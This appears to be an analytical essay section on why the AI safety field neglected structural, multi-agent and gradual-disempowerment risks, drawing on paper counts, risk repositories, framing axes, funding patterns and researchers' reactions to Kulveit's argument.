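*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers the whole field, not only companies, for the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers went through alignment papers, posts on the Alignment Forum (an online forum for researchers) and a year of Twitter, then sorted about 700 links by research agenda, a group of projects with similar methods or aims. The totals below leave out the review's separate lists for individual companies. Some papers appear under more than one agenda, so the listings add up to 772.

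| Area | Agendas | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving and controlling models without looking inside them | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to help with alignment | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |

Only 24 of the 62 multi-agent listings come from the two agendas on aligning multiple AI systems. Another 25 are mostly about whose values AI should follow and how it should fit into human institutions. The remaining 13 belong to "Aligning what?", which treats institutions, economies and cultures, among other things, as systems that people might align. This agenda comes closest to gradual disempowerment and accounts for less than 2 per cent of all listings.

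The reviewers also estimated how many full-time equivalents worked on many of the agendas. They put "Aligning what?" at 5 to 10 and reverse engineering, one branch of interpretability, at 100 to 200. They put the teams that adjust models after initial training at more than 500 "in some sense". Their estimates for the six multi-agent agendas total 40 to 65, though the actual number may be lower because one person can work on several agendas.

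Funding is harder to compare because the review usually names funders without giving amounts. For example, it lists the Future of Life Institute and the entrepreneur Emmett Shear as funders of "Aligning what?" but doesn't include how much either spent on it.

Delaney and colleagues had found no papers on control or on aligning multiple AI systems, but there were now 22 listings for the first and 24 for the second. The gaps evidently didn't last, though the increase is hard to measure because the earlier count covered only three companies.

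The reviewers acknowledged that they spent about two hours on each entry, left out misuse, policy and "indirect risk", and mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning subjects that people can already write papers about. A reader from AE Studio, a company in the review, found that the entry on the company's work had real links but apparently invented titles. Small differences in the number of people working on each agenda therefore mean little, though a difference between 10 and 100 is probably meaningful.

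### Counting lists of risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects other people's classifications of AI risks and sorts the risks into 24 types, which the 272 experts later judged. The table shows some results from the April 2025 version, which contained 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
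| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 57% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 3% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 16% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% |

The document and entry columns can give opposite impressions of how much attention a topic received. Competitive dynamics appeared in about 14 documents, but only briefly, with roughly one entry in each. Multi-agent risks appeared in only about three documents, but these examined them in detail and contained nearly 50 entries between them.

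The latest version of *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and 7 per cent of the documents mention multi-agent risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the nine most recent additions, including a research agenda for language models, which covers failures among several agents, and Chin's paper, which covers gradual loss of control.

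MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has no separate risk type for gradual disempowerment. The closest is loss of human agency, which it describes mostly in terms of individuals who delegate important decisions to AI and may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their own lives, or become mentally weaker. The case of a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes might instead belong under power centralisation or governance failure, so counting only one of these types would miss part of the risk.

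The repository also classifies risks by cause. In the April 2025 version, 34 per cent were intentional and 35 per cent unintentional, but for 31 per cent the source documents didn't make clear which they were. Some of those descriptions may have been vague, but Slattery and colleagues also observe that many risks arise from interactions between human decisions and AI behaviour, and that existing classifications rarely explain how.

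These figures measure how often people list a risk, not how much they study it. Finding out how to reduce "competitive dynamics" could take years, far longer than adding it to a list.

### What counts can show about cause

Whether a count can detect neglect depends on its categories, and the four counts above cover very different ground.

| Count | Interacting AI systems | Competition and other structural causes | Slow loss of human influence |
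|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | No category | No category | No category |
| Delaney and colleagues | Yes | Left out | No category |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | Yes | No category | Partly, under "Aligning what?" |
| Slattery and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly, spread over several types |

If a count has no category for a subject, it can't show whether anyone worked on that subject. The missing category is at most weak evidence of how the people who designed the count saw the field. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, left social factors out of their survey so that they could examine technical research in more detail, and said that future surveys could cover the rest.

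Even a complete count of papers wouldn't explain why researchers chose their subjects. Suppose they consider two risks equally likely and equally bad, but a year of work would reduce one by 1 per cent and the other by 0.1 per cent. They would have good reason to work on the first. If they did, their papers would look the same as those of researchers who had never heard of the second. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case for working on fast takeoff is another reason paper counts may not match beliefs.

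Changes over time would be better evidence. If work on a risk grew quickly after someone named it, while its apparent likelihood and the available research methods stayed the same, the lack of a name had probably held researchers back. The recent work on interacting AI systems isn't a clean test, because companies began selling AI agents around the same time, which made the subject more urgent and gave researchers real systems to study.

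A survey could also ask researchers directly how they chose their projects. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 75 people which catastrophes they expected, but their questions weren't designed to find out how those people thought anyone should respond. The later counts of papers cover different groups of researchers. If someone expected a slow loss of influence but worked on interpretability, neither the survey nor the counts would show whether they had judged interpretability more useful or had never seen a way to work on loss of influence.

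## Why some risks were left out

Paper counts alone can't show why researchers neglected some risks, but the dates when people named those risks and began to study them can rule out some explanations.

### The five axes compared

| Axis | What it varied | What both ends shared | What had no clear place | When someone named it | When sustained research began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow takeoff | How quickly AI goes beyond human ability | The danger grows with what AI can do | Slow loss of human influence, with or without a takeoff | 2019 as a scenario, 2025 as gradual disempowerment | 2025 |
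| One dominant power or many | How many actors hold power | A few identifiable actors win, fight or bargain | Harm from competition among systems that each work as intended | 2020 | About 2020, mostly on cooperation between AI systems |
| Tool or agent | Whether the system acts by itself | One system serves one user | Dependence on good advice | 2020, as "enfeeblement" | 2024 to 2026 |
| Accident or misuse | Whether anyone intended the harm | One person or system takes the last step | Harm from incentives | 2019 | Still patchy, except on nuclear strategy |
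| Present harm or future catastrophe | When the harm occurs and which systems cause it | Present harms stay limited, and catastrophes need much better AI | Ordinary harms that add up to a catastrophe | 2018 as "boring apocalypses", 2024 as accumulative risk | A few papers since 2022 |

The last column is approximate, because one essay isn't sustained research and nobody has agreed how many papers are.

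Most scenarios on these axes have a culprit and a moment when things go wrong. For example, an AI system escapes, a careless team wins the race, or a terrorist gets a recipe for a weapon. Each risk in the fourth column lacks a culprit, a moment of failure, or both, and usually lacks the culprit. A war that starts because submarines have become easy to find has a clear beginning, but perhaps nobody wanted it. Dependence on good advice has neither a culprit nor a moment of failure.

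These risks were left out for different reasons on different axes. The terms "accident" and "misuse" fit the pattern best, since both describe whoever or whatever took the last step before the harm. The takeoff axis included slow loss of influence, but at the slow end, which most people found reassuring. Multipolar scenarios included unintended harm from the start but lacked technical researchers to study them. In the last row, the problem was a division between AI ethics and existential risk research. AI ethics already studied continuing harms with no single moment of failure, but rarely as a route to catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) observed that much of the writing on existential risk began from hypothetical levels of AI capability, and looked instead for indirect routes to catastrophe from the narrow AI that already existed.

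ARCHES was an attempt to widen the field, but it covers only human extinction, because Critch and Krueger thought computer scientists would have a more focused discussion about a concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid. They left out futures in which people survive but don't flourish, partly to avoid a debate about which futures count. ARCHES therefore treats an economy without people as a route to extinction, and excludes futures in which people permanently lose their influence but stay alive. Critch and Krueger said that what they left out might still be important.

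### What happened after the naming

Research on structural risk mostly didn't grow soon after the term was introduced, which suggests that researchers lacked more than a word for it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe named structural risk in February 2019, and ARCHES followed 16 months later with a list of research directions. Critch then called "structural risk" a helpful framing and wrote that he expected the largest share of existential failures to come from problems other than individual misaligned systems. In 2024, Kilian still found little research on structural risks in general. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, from the same year, observed that people worried about relying too much on an AGI-like system but paid less attention to the chain of events that leads to such dependence. In September 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* made a similar complaint about the organisations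 that build AI.

Gradual disempowerment is better evidence that a name can draw attention to a risk. Christiano and Critch had described similar processes years earlier, yet within two years of the January 2025 paper the subject had a career profile, a study of 1.5 million conversations and a national news story. But AI had also improved enormously, and by 2025 people could watch software do office work that Christiano's readers in 2019 had to imagine. The name may also have done some harm, since one reader told Kulveit that "gradual" suggests decades when the process might take a few years or even months.

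People can change their position on a framing axis and still keep an assumption that both ends share. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019), an essay written at FHI, traces how this happened with takeoff. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had combined a sudden jump in capability with a failure of alignment. Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the jump but still saw alignment failure as the source of the danger. Others had proposed risks from misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes human values, but had worked out these arguments in less detail.

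That is what one would expect if the debate about speed had left the source of the danger unexamined. But Christiano and Grace may also have considered other sources and still thought misalignment the most important. One commenter suggested that part of the change was in who belonged to the field. Some people had surely already worried about misuse in 2010, but fewer of them were then part of the field, or "inside the fence".

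### Shell games and flinches

In 2025 Kulveit published an account of about a year and a half of conversations about gradual disempowerment. The account is one participant's view of how others reacted to his own argument. His co-authors had not agreed on the account, although he sometimes found that they had noticed similar patterns.

He called one of these patterns a shell game, after the street trick in which the pea is always under a different cup:

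1. Kulveit says that automation could take away most people's economic power. The listener answers that the state will redistribute the money.
2. He says that a state may become less responsive when it no longer needs people's work and taxes. The listener answers that democratic institutions and cultural values will prevent this.
3. He says that culture may drift away from human interests once machines produce and spread most of it. The listener suggests that economics or government may have a solution.

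Each answer is reasonable on its own, since states do regulate economies and culture does influence states. But Kulveit argues that all three weaken for the same reason, so people can't rely on one to correct the others. He met this response most often among people working on only one of them. A reader added that if every specialist expects the solution to come from a subject they know less about, nobody will work on it.

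Kulveit described intelligent listeners who seemed to follow the argument and then changed the subject, which he called a flinch. Some turned to details, such as whether machines would ever outcompete people at giving massages. Others decided that he was describing a multipolar scenario or retelling Christiano's story about AI that seeks influence. This second response is the most direct evidence that older framings kept people from considering the new argument, because these listeners replaced it with one they already knew.

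Alignment researchers often told Kulveit that the problem could wait, because either aligned AI would solve it or everyone was doomed anyway. He replied that nobody will have a superintelligence in their garage that faithfully represents them. He argued that a powerful company or government will probably build superintelligence, and that by then weaker AI will already have made people less important to that institution. He conceded that his argument matters most if AI doesn't suddenly take control first.

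Kulveit believes the argument is right, so people who reject it may seem to him to be avoiding it. One reader replied that most people hear a short summary and just think the argument is wrong. The reader had stopped after the executive summary because he or she expected power to be more concentrated and takeoff to be faster than the scenario required, though the reader called these reasons "weakly held". Kulveit answered that he meant people who did discuss the argument, not those who ignored it. His answer narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because people may change the subject either because they have a good objection or because they are uncomfortable. Kulveit ended by admitting he didn't know what was really going on.

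### Not knowing where to start

Another person, who worked on technical alignment, replied that the argument was important, different from earlier thinking about AI risk, and hard to refute. They had many ideas for technical alignment but none for gradual disempowerment, and noticed "an impulse to dismiss" the subject so they could carry on with work that was going well. They thought it made sense to stay in technical alignment themselves, but that others should consider switching. Another reader thought most people were consciously choosing to work on other dangers because those seemed more obviously real and more "shovel-ready". That reader wanted a detailed story of how a particular state or democracy might change.

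If tractability explains the neglect, people will accept that a risk matters but still work on something else, as the first reader did, and research will begin when methods or systems become available. Work on interacting AI agents fits the second prediction well, since it grew as companies began to sell agents. Google DeepMind's researchers also gave tractability as a reason for leaving structural risks out of their safety plan.

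The difficulty of studying some risks helps explain why they were left out, but it explains the field's favourite subjects less well. In the mid-2010s nobody knew how to prove that a superintelligence was safe, and there was none to study, but MIRI worked on the problem for years with millions of dollars in grants. It did have four mathematical questions to start from. By 2020, research on gradual losses had a possible starting point too. To detect widespread enfeeblement, in which people grow mentally or physically weaker because AI helps them, ARCHES suggested tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills. That would be a large project, but researchers could begin it without a theory of superintelligence.

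Tractability also depends on earlier research. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, his follow-up to ARCHES, Critch argued that companies can more easily dismiss a public demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away than if they are one year away. He wanted computer scientists to anticipate what the public would demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years and start developing the methods early. On this view, researchers who avoid a subject because it is intractable may help keep it intractable.

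Sociologists of science call this kind of missing research "undone science". *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines it as research that social movements or other civil society groups consider potentially of broad benefit, but that institutions leave unfunded, unfinished or ignored. In one of the paper's cases, industry wanted regulators to judge each chlorinated chemical around the Great Lakes of North America separately. Greenpeace and a joint American and Canadian advisory body wanted governments to treat the chemicals as a class, because there were tens of thousands of them and they interacted in complicated ways.

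Testing 1,000 chemicals one at a time takes 1,000 tests, but testing every pair takes 499,500. Some critics therefore thought the research could not be done, and that calls for more tests of individual chemicals supported a regulatory system that could never catch up. Testing AI models one at a time likewise doesn't show how they behave together.

The comparison has limits. The campaigners in Frickel and colleagues' cases mostly challenged an industry or a scientific establishment from outside, whereas Dafoe, Critch, Krueger and Kulveit all worked on AI risk and had no trouble publishing. Three of the four cases also came from environmental and health research, and Frickel and colleagues didn't claim their findings applied to every field.

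### Judging a risk smaller, or leaving it for later

A question that a campaigner sees as undone science may seem not worth pursuing to other researchers. Frickel and colleagues use the term "negative knowledge" for research that people consider dangerous or not worth doing. Such neglect may be sensible, but somebody must have made that judgement before or during the neglect.

Some people had addressed related questions before 2025, including Cotton-Barratt and Ord on slow takeoff and Drexler on delegating strategic decisions to AI. Davidson's objections to gradual disempowerment are more detailed, but he wrote them in response to the 2025 paper of that name, so they can't explain why so few people had worked on the subject before then.

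In the 2020 survey, the median respondent gave slow loss roughly the same probability as the "Superintelligence" scenario, which suggests that researchers didn't generally think it less likely. They may still have thought it could wait. Others hadn't judged how likely the risks were. A safety researcher who commented on Adamczewski's essay knew less about the risks unrelated to alignment, did no work on them, and wrote that they could be real but "I have no idea how likely the risks are". The same researcher thought these risks, which already had names by then, deserved more investigation.

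### Employers, funders and careers

Companies need systems that work, so they have a reason to fund some safety research regardless of anyone's views on extinction. If incentives explain neglect, the research areas that help sell products should be the least neglected. Critch's follow-up to ARCHES gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for usefulness to existential safety and for neglect. The table below shows six of them, and its last column is a prediction.

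| Research area | Usefulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping systems reliable in new conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Theory of agents | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch thought companies would always work on reliability because they can't sell products without it, and the first two rows fit that explanation. Fairness fits it less well. Its neglect score fell by four points in five years, as much as the score for preference learning, but Critch attributed fairness research to public pressure on companies, so commercial incentives evidently aren't the only ones that matter. The scores are one researcher's opinion, and Critch called them "entirely subjective".

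Incentives can also discourage work that an employer would rather not see. Around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to take on. In a similar argument about plans for the future, Kulveit said that the companies' founders had worried about power and technical risk, and that their strategies dated from a time when influence over the technology seemed sufficient. He pointed to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses cures for disease in detail but says little about the economy except that society will need to talk about it.

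Companies' tighter publication rules can't fully explain the neglect of structural risk, because researchers were already neglecting it before the rules changed. In the essay where they named structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI and FHI for institutional support. Employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic later published on networks of agents and on disempowerment in conversations, though neither company had an obvious commercial reason to draw attention to these problems.

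The field's main funders have mostly paid for other work. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that OpenAI offered grants specifically for technical work on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI. AlgorithmWatch is an advocacy group, and a large total doesn't show which work went unfunded. Transformer reports that a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism also pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

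Training affects what the next researchers consider a normal project. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In its example, a computer science student joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company, then spends evenings reading the community's papers on how to make language models safer.

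At every step, the student meets people who chose their own subjects in much the same way. This can make a subject popular, as with interpretability. Two academics quoted by Transformer joked about why people join it: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Interpretability may deserve the attention, as Critch's score of 8 suggests, but a subject with no supervisors, grants or students has trouble attracting attention. One of Kulveit's readers similarly predicted that a recommendation from somebody prestigious would win Kulveit's argument far more support than making it 50 per cent better.

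The AI safety community can accommodate unfamiliar ideas. Christiano, Critch and Kulveit all published theirs on the community's forums, where many people read and debated them. But one of Kulveit's readers had supported many new theories there and, for lack of time, never mentioned them again.

Taboos, as well as money, influence which questions researchers avoid. Frickel and colleagues discuss some American alcohol researchers who wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but held back because campaigns for lifelong abstinence had made the idea taboo. Individual decisions like these can change the direction of a whole field without much change in funding.

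### Who could have done the work

Zwetsloot and Dafoe said in 2019 that the field needed social scientists and historians. If missing skills were the main reason some risks were left out, researchers should have made progress first on subjects that another discipline already had suitable methods for studying, even if no framing axis emphasised them.

Scholars of deterrence studied how AI might make nuclear weapons vulnerable. By the late 2010s, researchers had also written extensively about automation and unemployment, and Critch and Krueger cite seven works on the subject from 2011 to 2017. They also credit Alan Turing with arguing in 1951 that machines might together become too powerful for people to stop. People had thus studied parts of gradual disempowerment for years, but usually without asking what would happen to elections or public debate once the state no longer needed workers.

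Kulveit guessed in 2025 that fewer than ten economists took the whole argument seriously, and he thought its mix of disciplines made it hard to sell as a grant proposal. A reader who replied to Critch's follow-up raised the same difficulty. The reader called improving institutions before AI changes them one of the most important things anyone could do for the world, but added that computer scientists probably weren't the best people to do it.

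Yet the field did have some social scientists with relevant expertise. Dafoe, a political scientist, wrote a research agenda for the Governance of AI Program that included the politics between companies, governments and the public, and what ideal governance of advanced AI would look like. The agenda didn't lead quickly to sustained research on slow loss of influence, so having a few social scientists was not enough.

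The lack of skills may be partly an effect of framing. People who think of AI risk as a matter of accidents hire engineers, who then find more engineering problems. Framing and missing skills are therefore hard to treat as rival explanations, although better framing alone wouldn't have provided the missing economists.

### Favoured scenarios that lost support

Framing axes made some scenarios prominent, but they do not seem to have controlled what researchers believed. Most respondents to the 2020 survey had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence", the best-known of these scenarios, although it stood at the fast end of one axis and the unipolar end of another. Adamczewski had described the same shift in published arguments the year before. When AI progress accelerated in 2026, some forecasters raised their estimates of a rapid takeoff again. Both changes suggest that people were responding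 to arguments and evidence.

Prominent research areas could also attract few researchers. MIRI's theory of agents suited a fast takeoff better than almost any other programme, but it was the most neglected area in Critch's table. He estimated that MIRI's small staff produced about half the world's progress on it. He also valued it more for teaching people to question their assumptions than for directly reducing existential risk.

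Beliefs seem to have changed more easily than research, since the people who ran the survey thought "Superintelligence" had still received the most scrutiny. A mathematician can stop believing in a sudden takeoff after reading a good essay, but may need years of training to do useful research on how states depend on taxpayers.
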